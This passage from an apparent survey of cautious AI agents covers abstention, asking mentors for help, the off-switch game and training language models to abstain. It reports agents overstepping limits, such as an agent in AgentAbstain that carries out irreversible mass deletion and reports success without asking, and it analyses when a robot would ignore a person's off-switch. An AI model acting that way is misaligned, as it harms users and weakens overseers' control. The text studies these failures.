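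With that width, Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is at most of the order of:

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

The first part of the bound covers mistakes inside the trusted region, and the second covers gains the agent misses by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the probability in the second part falls toward zero as T grows, because the trusted radius keeps expanding. The whole bound therefore grows more slowly than T.

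For one-dimensional inputs the main exponent is 2/3. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the same exponent for a standard problem in which the inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the possibility of unlimited losses does not change it. But the exponent approaches 1 as the number of dimensions rises, and the guarantee weakens accordingly:

| Dimensions n | Exponent | T^exponent for T = 1,000 |
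|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 100 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 178 |
| 10 | 11/12 | 562 |
| 100 | 101/102 | 935 |

The logarithms weaken the bound further. With n = 1 and L = 1, the first part of the bound is about 4,800 for 1,000 rounds, although an agent that always abstains cannot lose more than 1,000. If the bound's omitted constants were 1, it would improve on always abstaining only after about 25 million rounds, or about 10²⁰ rounds with n = 2. The theorem establishes that cautious learning works eventually, but it does not predict how an agent will perform in a realistic number of rounds.

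High dimensions also change how often the agent abstains. With ten dimensions and 1,000 rounds, the trusted region contains roughly 200 billion bins. Unless its inputs are tightly clustered, the agent will rarely see the same bin twice, and because it commits in every untried bin, it will commit almost everywhere inside the region. With a hundred dimensions, the agent will instead almost always abstain if each coordinate follows a standard bell curve, because a typical input then lies about 10 from the origin, outside the trusted radius of 6.9.

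Liaw and Plaut also ran simulations of up to 500,000 rounds with one-dimensional inputs. They compared their cautious algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and a standard algorithm that explores without regard to distance. In the most informative tests, the reward for committing was 1 − distance. When the inputs followed a bell curve, the standard algorithm did well because very distant inputs almost never came up. When they followed a Cauchy distribution, which produces far more extreme values, the standard algorithm suffered enormous losses, while the cautious one learned where to commit. At 1,000 rounds, about 9% of the Cauchy inputs would fall outside the trusted radius. Liaw and Plaut could not find another risk-sensitive algorithm that allowed a fair comparison, so the simulations show only that some caution works better than none.

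### Optimism inside the trusted region

When the agent meets the standing gamble at a familiar input, it keeps accepting, because the gamble's average value is +0.4 and the upper estimate stays positive. It loses 5 about once in ten rounds, but its regret is zero, because regret depends on average rewards and committing is better on average. In the model, each loss is noise around a positive average.

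The agent would also be slow to leave a bad gamble. Because the rewards of +1 and −5 are 6 apart, the standard allowance for noise is a σ of 3. With T still 1,000 and c still 1, γ(k) is about 16/√k, so the upper estimate is still about +11 after a loss on the first try. If the chance of a loss were one in five instead of one in ten, the gamble would be worth −0.2, and the agent would need more than 25,000 commits to rule it out. Over 1,000 rounds it would almost certainly never stop, and would take about 200 losses of 5.

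Liaw and Plaut argue for pessimism when evidence is insufficient, but their algorithm is pessimistic only about distance. Inside the trusted region, it adds a margin to its estimate, whereas the pessimistic value estimates in the previous section subtract one. Subtracting a margin can keep an agent from ever gathering the data it needs to accept the standing gamble. Adding a margin avoids this problem by letting the agent accept harm while it learns, which is reasonable if it can absorb every loss in the trusted region.

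How large a loss the agent will risk depends on the units of reward and on L. The trusted radius grows with T because a longer run gives the agent more time to make up for a loss. Over 500,000 rounds the radius is 13.1, and where the reward is 1 − distance, the agent will test bins in which each commit loses about 12. The algorithm has no information about whether a loss of 12 would destroy the agent. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T, since any finite loss becomes small compared with a long enough run. They suggest that future work could model catastrophe as a state the agent cannot escape.

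The algorithm also requires L, σ² and T in advance. Restarting with a longer horizon each time is a standard way to handle an unknown T, but an unknown L is more serious. If the designer sets L to 1 and the true value is 10, an average loss at the edge of a 6.9 radius could reach 69.

### Declining teaches the agent nothing

When the agent abstains, it receives 0 whatever committing would have brought, so it never learns whether it was right to refuse. In the Dayan and Huys model, the agent likewise never learned whether it was right to avoid the states that inhibition kept it from visiting. Once the abstaining agent rules out a bin, it never tries that bin again, even if conditions there improve. It also collects no evidence about anything beyond the trusted radius.

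The agent could still infer something about an input's value from its neighbors. If L is 1 and the value of committing at the edge of the trusted region is +0.5, every input within 0.5 of that point must have a value of at least zero, so the agent could safely extend the region. Similarly, if a bin in the worked example has a true value of −0.5, the four bins on either side of it cannot have positive values. The algorithm does not use this inference and tests each of those bins separately. Liaw and Plaut suggest both inferences as possible improvements.

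Computer scientists have studied this one-sided feedback as "apple tasting" since at least 2000. The learner finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it. Suppose there are 100 varieties with 100 apples each, and at most one variety is good. Tasting one apple of each variety can lead to up to 100 mistakes, while refusing every apple may mean missing 100 good ones. If the learner were also told whether each refused apple was good, it could refuse one apple of each variety and make at most one mistake.

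In the usual version of the problem, the environment decides which apple comes next. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose the order. They prove that, when some rule in a known set labels every apple correctly, the number of unavoidable mistakes either stays constant, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of apples, grows roughly as its square root, or grows in proportion to it. Which of the four occurs depends on how complex the set of rules is. Unlike Liaw and Plaut's agent, this learner can start with the most informative apples. However, all mistakes in apple tasting count equally, so none can be catastrophic.

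Abstaining would be much more useful if the agent could still observe the outcome. *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention* (Yang, Jin and Tan, 2024) studies an agent that can. For example, an advertiser might pay a fixed price per sale instead of per click, which removes the risk but still reveals how well the advertisement works. In the running example, an agent that abstained for 100 rounds while observing the outcomes would give up 40 in expected reward and see about ten losses without incurring any. Yang and colleagues remark that without this information, abstaining in their model would amount to skipping the round.

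### Safe defaults that earn something

In other work on fallback actions, the agent builds up reward by taking the default action, which then allows it to explore. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to try new versions of its website while keeping its total expected reward, at every point, to at least 90% of what the current version would have earned. If the current version earns 0.5 per round, each round of using it adds a surplus of 0.05 over the required 0.45. A new version might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45 of the surplus, so the company can try one after nine rounds with the current version.

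The algorithm of Wu and colleagues keeps a cautious estimate of this surplus and explores whenever the surplus would remain positive. They prove that alternating in this way leads to less regret than building up a large surplus before exploring. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter condition, under which every action must have an expected reward of at least a set fraction of the default's, so an agent cannot use past rewards to offset a bad trial.

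A surplus protects the agent because Wu and colleagues assume that average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent knows the most it can lose in a trial. If a trial could lose 1,000, the company would need about 20,000 rounds of saving first, and if losses had no limit, no surplus would be enough. In the standing example, abstaining also earns 0, so it never builds up a surplus. Liaw and Plaut rely instead on losses growing no faster than distance, and need neither a limit on losses everywhere nor a default that earns anything.

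### Is distance a good measure of unfamiliarity?

An agent that uses distance can hold back before it has any reason to expect harm. Liaw and Plaut's agent stays out of the unfamiliar room from the first section if the room is far enough from the origin, but it also stays out of distant rooms that are safe.

The rule depends on the features the agent uses to measure distance. Neural networks learn features that help with their training task, and these may leave out whatever makes a new input different. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Given one image of a dog and one from a training class, a standard distance measure rated the dog as less familiar only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the network to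 tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily.

More varied training data does not reliably fix this. Li and colleagues took features from four networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of images, and trained a separate classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. The classifier still could not fully separate the two groups on the harder tests. Selecting the features that best revealed one kind of unfamiliar image also made other kinds harder to detect, so a designer would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

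These experiments tested classifiers, but agents that act have the same problem. If a dog and a cat have almost the same features and treating a dog as a cat is disastrous, the reward changes sharply over a tiny distance. No reasonable value of L describes such a change, so the guarantee does not apply. The dog's features also fall well inside the trusted region, where the agent commits.

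## An agent that may ask for help

An agent that asks for help, unlike one that declines to act, gets an answer it can reuse. Asking can also increase the immediate reward. In the standing example, a helper who can foresee the outcome raises the average reward from 0.4 to 0.9, so asking increases the net reward if the penalty for asking is less than 0.5.

An imperfect helper can still be worth asking. If the helper judges each case correctly with probability q, deferring is worth 0.9q − 0.5(1 − q) before any penalty for asking. With a helper who is right 90% of the time, deferring is worth 0.76, and asking is worthwhile for penalties up to 0.36. If the helper is right less than 64% of the time, the agent does better alone even when there is no penalty for asking.

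### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used similar reasoning to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot in their game can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's objective is to maximize what the person values, but it is uncertain what that is. Its incentive to wait, Δ, is:

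Δ = value of waiting − value of acting or of switching off, whichever is higher

If the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot believes the action could be either good or bad for the person. Suppose the robot gives a 90% chance that the action is worth +1 to the person and a 10% chance that it is worth −5. Waiting is then worth 0.9 and acting 0.4, so Δ is 0.5. If the robot becomes 99% sure the action is good, Δ shrinks to 0.05, and any penalty for asking larger than that would make it act alone.

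Waiting is valuable only because the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. If lightning tripped the switch at random, waiting could only reduce the expected 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. This person lets an action worth U go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. In the running example, waiting is worth 0.65 when β is 1 but only 0.36 when β is 5. When β is above about 3.9, the robot does better by ignoring the person. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

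A designer could strengthen the incentive to wait by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a robot that asks so often that it is too inefficient to be worth having.

A more serious objection is that the person may know less than the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

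| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best reply is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. This is worth 1.75, because the older code does little damage when it fails. The best policy therefore sometimes has the assistant act without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

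Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything the assistant knows. Between that case and its opposite, the effect of information is hard to predict, because giving the user more information, or letting the two exchange a limited number of messages, can make the best assistant defer less often. These results assume that asking carries no penalty and that the game lasts one step, so they don't cover an agent that could learn from the answers and ask less over time.

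### Asking in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that may ask a mentor for help at every step. The mentor answers by showing what they would do in the present state. The agent never observes a reward, so it learns only from these answers. Its regret is the mentor's total reward minus its own when both start from the same state. If the agent falls into a trap, as in the Heaven or Hell problem, its regret includes all the reward it loses afterward, because the mentor's run avoids the trap.

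The agent needs a way to apply an answer to more than one state. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means an action the mentor chose in one state is almost as safe in a nearby state as the mentor's own choice there. The difference in the probability of avoiding catastrophe is at most L times the distance between the two states. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also holds for a 3.1 mm spot in the same place.

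The agent runs a default algorithm that predicts what the mentor would do. Before it follows a prediction, it finds the nearest stored case in which the mentor chose that same action. If that case is farther away than ε, the agent asks, copies the mentor and stores the answer. The threshold depends on the number of steps, T, and the number of dimensions of the state, n:

ε = T^(−1/(n+1))

With 10,000 steps, ε is 0.01 in one dimension and about 0.16 in four. Whether a state counts as familiar depends on the proposed action. Suppose the state is a single number, the mentor has braked at 0.500 and driven on at 0.530, and the agent is now at 0.507. If the default algorithm proposes braking, the agent brakes, because the nearest braking case is 0.007 away, which is within ε. If the algorithm proposes driving on, the agent asks for help, because the nearest case of driving on is 0.023 away, which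 is more than ε.

### From predicting the mentor to earning reward

The proof begins with a simpler problem and extends the result in three steps, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions. There, the agent predicts the mentor's action and finds out after each prediction what the action was. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known and sufficiently simple set, existing algorithms make few mistakes. Suppose one of these algorithms makes at most one mistake.

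In the first reduction, the agent asks for help on a random fraction of the steps and learns only from those answers. In one dimension with 10,000 steps, the recommended number of random questions is 1,000. Asking on one-tenth of the steps instead of every step raises the limit on expected mistakes tenfold, to ten.

The second reduction adds the distance rule, which limits the damage from each remaining mistake. The agent follows a wrong prediction only when the mentor chose the same action in a state within 0.01 of the present one. If L is 1, each mistake adds at most 0.01 to the risk of catastrophe, and ten mistakes add at most 0.1 over the whole run. This bound shrinks as the run gets longer, because a larger T means a smaller ε, and it is about 0.03 for a million steps.

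The third reduction turns a bound on the added risk of catastrophe into a bound on regret, the reward an agent loses relative to its mentor, without changing the algorithm. An agent can fall behind its mentor by reaching worse states or by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. Plaut and colleagues show that the loss from worse states is at most the total added risk times the number of steps, T, and the loss from worse actions is at most the total added risk. In the example, the regret is therefore at most about 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000, or 0.1 per step.

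Both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic and constant factors. Both therefore approach zero per step, so the agent eventually performs about as well as its mentor while rarely asking for help. The table shows how slowly this happens in higher dimensions.

| Dimensions n | ε for T = 10,000 | Exponent | T^exponent for T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
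| 1 | 0.01 | 3/4 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 9/10 | 3,981 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 21/22 | 6,579 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 201/202 | 9,554 |

If the omitted constants were 1, the agent would ask on about 10% of steps in one dimension and 96% in a hundred dimensions. In four dimensions, it would take ten billion steps to bring the rate down to 10%. The rate rises with dimension because the agent needs more stored cases to cover the space. Plaut and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm with the same exponent for environments where every error is recoverable, so irreversibility does not make the exponent worse. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded cases at the start, so that it does not have to cover the whole space by asking.

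This agent performs only as well as its mentor. If the mentor always accepts the standing gamble, the agent learns to accept it, and if the mentor always declines, the agent gives up 0.4 a round without incurring any regret. The agent can reach 0.9 only if the state includes the information the mentor uses to predict the outcome. If the mentor relies on something the agent cannot observe, the agent sees the mentor accept and decline in what looks like the same state, which violates the model's assumptions.

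### Pessimism about what has never happened

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, rely on the agent's beliefs instead of a distance. Their agent considers many models of the world and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. It collects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then picks the policy with the best worst case across those models.

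Suppose the agent has three models of the standing gamble. It gives 60% probability to a model in which the chance of loss is 10%, 30% to one in which it is 20%, and 10% to one in which it is 50%. The gamble is worth +0.4, −0.2 and −2 in these models, respectively. With a β of 0.5, the agent considers only the first model and accepts. With a β of 0.8, it also considers the second, and it declines because the worst case is now −0.2.

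Pessimism would keep this agent from exploring, so it can defer to a mentor. At each step it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of zero, the lowest possible reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

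Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, the agent can imagine a world that is exactly like the real one until the event occurs and gives no reward afterward. No experience can count against this imagined world until the event happens. If β is high enough, the agent keeps it under consideration and avoids any plan that would cause the event. The designer does not have to name the event or even know about it. The probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time is at most:

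(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the agent's initial belief in the true model, and c is its belief in the imagined world relative to the true one. If both are 1%, keeping the probability below 1% requires a β of 0.999999. Complicated events tend to have a smaller c, so they require even more pessimism. The rule also blocks unprecedented beneficial events, unless the mentor causes them first.

Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for a powerful agent, because calculating these beliefs is intractable unless the set of models is very simple. They also give no limit on how much reward the agent can lose in a finite time. However, their agent can surpass its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads always pays 1 and tails only 0.5. The pessimistic agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

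Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a finite limit for a narrower problem, with a fixed number of states, actions and hypotheses. The proof assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and chooses the best action with at least some small probability. The agent picks a hypothesis according to its beliefs and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still under consideration rules out the advisor taking that action. If one does, the agent lets the advisor choose.

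The advisor can be mediocre, because the agent uses the advisor's choices mainly to learn what is safe and works out for itself what is best. For a discount factor γ, the limit on regret grows as 1/(1 − γ)^(3/4) and the limit on the number of delegations as 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). With a γ of 0.9999, or a horizon of about 10,000 steps, these terms are 1,000 and 10. Both limits also grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so a hundred hypotheses would multiply them by at least 1,000.

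Plaut and colleagues object that an agent with a finite number of states can eventually ask about every one, whereas a real agent rarely sees the same state twice. Their own method handles infinitely many states but, unlike Kosoy's, needs a way to measure the distance between them.

### Experiments on when to ask

These algorithms come with proofs but no experiments. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested simpler rules on 19 simulated tasks, including mazes, video games and moving objects with a robot arm. The agent had mastered an easier or different version of each task and had never worked with an expert. On the new version, it chose at every step whether to act itself or let an expert program act. Each step by the expert reduced the agent's reward by a fraction of the average reward per step, and the researchers varied that fraction from low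 to high. The final version of the paper, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), is named after the set of tasks, which other researchers can use.

The team compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 trained policies. With some methods, the agent asked for help when it had little confidence in its chosen action. Others used an out-of-distribution detector, which measures how far an input lies from the training data. With a much simpler method, the agent asked at random, with a probability tuned in advance. No method performed best on more than three of the 19 tasks, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods on several.

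Asking when confidence was low worked significantly better than using the detector on ten of the 19 tasks. This is weak support for the distance rule in practice, although the team tried only one type of detector and, unlike Plaut and colleagues, did not measure distance separately for each action. An agent can also know what to do in an unfamiliar place, and asking then wastes the expert's time.

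Danesh and colleagues then trained a policy to decide when to ask for help, using the new tasks themselves with the expert present, which a real agent could not do beforehand. This policy did substantially better than the simple rules on ten of the 19 tasks, so the information needed to ask well was often available but the rules did not use it. On 15 tasks, such policies did better when given the raw observations than when given only the agent's internal signals, so training an agent to do a task evidently does not teach it to recognize when it will fail.

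The experiments measured average reward and applied a fixed penalty for help, so they do not show whether asking prevents rare disasters. The researchers also left out tasks where they could not simulate the test conditions well enough to choose among policies.

Help can also make things worse. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra controlled a simulated robot and could hand control to a policy trained for robots. With one such policy available, the model failed 59 episodes that it had solved alone. Some of these failures may be due to chance, and the figure does not account for episodes that the model solved only with the policy's help. In some of the failed episodes, the model had called on the policy to recover from a mishap, such as dropping a bar of soap. A specialist policy may not be much help in the unusual situations that lead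 an agent to ask for it.

### Distance, mentors and time

A useful distance has to separate states that call for different actions. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, then spots of 3 and 3.1 mm would have to count as far apart. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent does not need to know L or have a full map of the states, since it only has to find the nearest stored case. But their proof assumes that the agent measures this distance perfectly, which they compare to a perfect out-of-distribution detector, and nobody has one. If the agent relied on a network that places a dog among its cats, like the classifier in the previous section, it would follow its default algorithm exactly when it should ask for help.

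The mentor has to be competent in the unfamiliar state, where people may also have little experience. Danesh and colleagues met this condition by training most of their expert programs on the test tasks and, for the robot-arm tasks, using existing programs with rules specific to each task. What the agent asks for also matters. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who would never cause a disaster may still fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to one. A mentor who chooses the action is therefore safer than one who only approves or vetoes the agent's plan, like the person in the off-switch game.

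Human mentors are also scarce. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system could have its own supervisor, and a supervisor shared among many may be busy when a question comes. They add that an agent may have to behave safely until help arrives. The mentor algorithms do not account for this delay, because in them the answer always comes before the next action.

How long an agent should be willing to wait for help depends on what can happen while it waits. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a gamble that stays open, waiting up to seven steps for a perfect helper is better than accepting the gamble immediately. But if each step of waiting carries a 5% chance of a loss of 5, two steps cancel the benefit of asking. An agent that asks for help while moving fast therefore needs a safe way to wait as well as a helper.

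*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that an expert is rarely available at the moment conditions change, and instead uses a group of networks that control a simulated machine together. Each network learns from the group's combined choice, which gives less weight to networks that output higher uncertainty. The group recovered from failed and noisy sensors without an expert, but only when each network had trained with parts of its input hidden at random. The method depends on some of the networks still being right, because if all of them are confidently wrong about a new danger, each will learn the same mistake from the others.

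## Language-model agents trained to abstain or ask

A language model needs no extra mechanism to abstain or ask for help, because it can write "I don't know" or ask the user a question. It still has to learn when to do so, and what it learns depends largely on how its developers score its answers. Language models now also work as agents that search the web, run commands and plan robots' actions, so they can act on a wrong guess.

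### When answering is worthwhile

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses c, and abstaining earns 0. A model with a probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p) × c from answering. This is positive when:

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 0.5 when c is 1, 0.75 when c is 3, and 0.9 when c is 9. In the running example, c is 5 and the threshold is 0.83, so a model with 90% confidence answers.

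When c is 0, the threshold is also 0 and the model should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks reward guessing in this way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 on average if it guesses and 60 if it abstains. If c were 1, each wrong answer would lose a point, and guessing would score 40 on average while abstaining would still score 60.

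Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the question. The instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake does, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the task and the user. An agent that can delete files still needs some estimate of that harm.

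The formula also requires confidence scores that distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated because it matches the success rate, but the model would answer every question when c is 1 and none when c is 5. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a thesis on models that abstain when their confidence is low, Rabanser (2025) explains that calibration alone cannot fix errors in how a model ranks its answers by confidence.

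### How the reward teaches or discourages abstention

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the model attempt each question several times. It then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. For example, if a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a group with one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions averages 0.125. The abstentions and wrong answers fall below that average by the same amount, so training makes both less likely.

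If wrong answers earn −1 instead, the average falls to −0.5. The two abstentions, which earn 0, are then above average and become more likely. With five right answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions, the average would be +0.5 and abstaining would become less likely. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reward, which the earlier method TruthRL uses, fixes the threshold for answering at 0.5.

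Pan and colleagues' method adds an extra push toward abstaining when most of the model's answers to a question are wrong, and away from it when most are right. The push changes direction at 50%, so it strengthens the training signal without moving the threshold. In a single training run, the method did better than the TruthRL reward on 17 of 31 datasets, which is weak evidence of an improvement. They also describe a method that does move the threshold. The user sets a required confidence, t, and abstaining earns a reward of 2t − 1, so a threshold of 0.83 gives a reward of 0.66.

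### Abstention-aware training for a search agent

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches Wikipedia several times before answering a question. Their method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a variable amount, r, for abstaining. The agent should therefore answer when its chance of being right exceeds r. Fixing r at 0.83 would have the same effect as setting c to 5.

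A fixed r can make the agent abstain far too often. When the agent learned to search from scratch, an r of only 0.05 led it to abstain on 99.9% of questions. Searching takes many steps and rarely succeeds at first, so a small but certain reward for abstaining can exceed the expected reward for searching. GRPO rarely corrects this, because when every attempt in a group is an abstention, they all earn the same reward and the agent learns nothing from them.

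AWA-RL instead sets a base reward for each question. Before this training, Zhang and colleagues estimate the probability, p, that a version of the agent that never abstains would answer the question correctly. The base reward is then:

base reward = 1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ

Here γ is not a discount factor but a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. A lower γ makes abstaining less attractive.

| Estimated chance of success, p | Base reward, γ = 1 | Base reward, γ = 0.2 |
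|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

If the estimates are still accurate, an agent with a γ of 1 should answer when p is above 0.5, and one with a γ of 0.2 when p is above about 0.25.

A second adjustment responds to how often the agent actually abstains. Let m be the average base reward in a batch of questions, which serves as the expected abstention rate and cannot go below 0.05, and let a be the actual rate. The final reward for abstaining is:

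r = base − (a − m)/(1 − m) × (base + 1) if a is above m

r = base + (m − a)/m × (1 − base) if a is below m

For a question with a base reward of 0.37 in a batch where m is 20%, the abstention reward r falls to about −0.3 if the agent abstains on 60% of the batch and rises to about 0.7 if it abstains on only 10%. This correction prevents the collapse that a fixed reward can cause. But while r is negative, a wrong answer earns more than an abstention, so the agent does better to invent an answer than to admit that it found none.

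In the main comparison, a 7-billion-parameter language model was trained first on 5,000 examples of a stronger model's searches and then by reinforcement learning on 5,000 questions. The table gives averages over three sets of test questions. The last two columns use the scoring rule from the start of this section.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
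| No reward for abstaining | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | +12 | −163 |
| Same, with 30% unanswerable questions | 55.7% | 42.5% | 1.8% | +13 | −157 |
| Imitation only, 10% of examples abstaining | 52.5% | 36.6% | 10.9% | +16 | −131 |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | +22 | −88 |
| Fixed reward of 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | +30 | −27 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | +25 | −87 |
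| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | +30 | −34 |

With a γ of 0.2, AWA-RL cut wrong answers by more than a third and lost only 2.3 right answers per hundred questions. The fixed reward of 0.2 produced about as many errors but four fewer right answers per hundred, so adjusting the reward to the question helped. At the stricter settings, the two methods performed almost equally well.

Zhang and colleagues prefer a γ of 0.2 because it best balances the share of all questions answered correctly against the share of attempted answers that are correct. Their measure of this balance rose from 0.556 without a reward for abstaining to 0.585. However, the best γ depends on how harmful a mistake is. A γ of 1 scores higher when a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains. At the standing example's c of 5, every agent in the table does worse than one that always abstains, because at most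 about three-quarters of its attempted answers are correct, which is below the 83% threshold.

AWA-RL bases its reward on how hard a question is, not on how much damage a wrong answer would do. The agent therefore gets a low reward for abstaining on an easy question, even if a wrong answer would be disastrous. To use AWA-RL as a safety method, a designer would have to add the size of the harm to the reward. The tests also cover only one small model and one kind of task.

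### Whether models abstain when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions, many of which have no definite answer. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not give the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were worse. Training two models to reason lowered their abstention by 24% on average, even on math and science questions, which such training usually covers. Letting models write out more working generally improved accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

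Those models are now old. Pan and colleagues tested three newer ones, which their developers have since replaced, on six of the benchmark's datasets. The table shows how often each model abstained when it should have.

| Type of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known answer | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Unclear what the user means | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Matter of opinion | 86% | 93% | 100% |
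| Math problem with missing information | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premise | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| Answer may have changed since training | 73% | 36% | 20% |

Judging from the percentages, each dataset probably contributed only a few dozen such questions, so small differences mean little. The models did well when the question was clearly unanswerable as written. They did worse when they had to notice that something was missing or out of date, which is closer to the problem of the unfamiliar room in the first section.

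### Robots and irreversible actions

Models that plan for robots abstain much less. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six models photographs of real scenes with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Some mentioned objects that were not in the scene, and others were contradictory, such as a request to get a block without touching it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, abstained on 16.5%, and the lowest-scoring model on 9.2%. The models only wrote plans, and no robot carried them out.

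The models were worst at ambiguous requests, such as one to move "the wooden block" when there were several. They abstained on 2.6% of these, compared with 41.3% of requests for an absent object. Yeke and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's failures and found that it most often picked one of the possible targets. In other cases it invented an object, or planned to squeeze something to learn a property the robot had no sensor for. As in *AbstentionBench*, more reasoning led to less abstention.

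A robot that picks at random between two blocks is right half of the time, so guessing is reasonable if moving the wrong block does less harm than moving the right one does good. Guessing between two medicine bottles would be a poor policy. The benchmark expects the agent to hold back on every instruction, however harmful a mistake would be, so its scores are a better measure of caution than of danger.

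*AgentAbstain* (2026) includes cases where a wrong action could clearly do serious harm. In one, the instructions progressed from archiving a limited set of items to mass deletion. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the deletion and reported success, without asking for confirmation or mentioning that the deletion was irreversible. In another, an agent attempted a $5 million transfer that failed only because the account had too little money. A test that checked only whether the money had moved would have counted that agent as safe. These are selected failures, so they show that agents can behave this way but not how often they do.

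A developer can also put a check between the agent and its tools, like the safety filters described earlier. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) built a program that inspects shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. A similar check on edits to program code let one silent error through in 8,320 trials. Such a check suits malformed actions, but the mass deletion was presumably a valid command that should not have been run without asking.

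### Uncertainty that doesn't change the action

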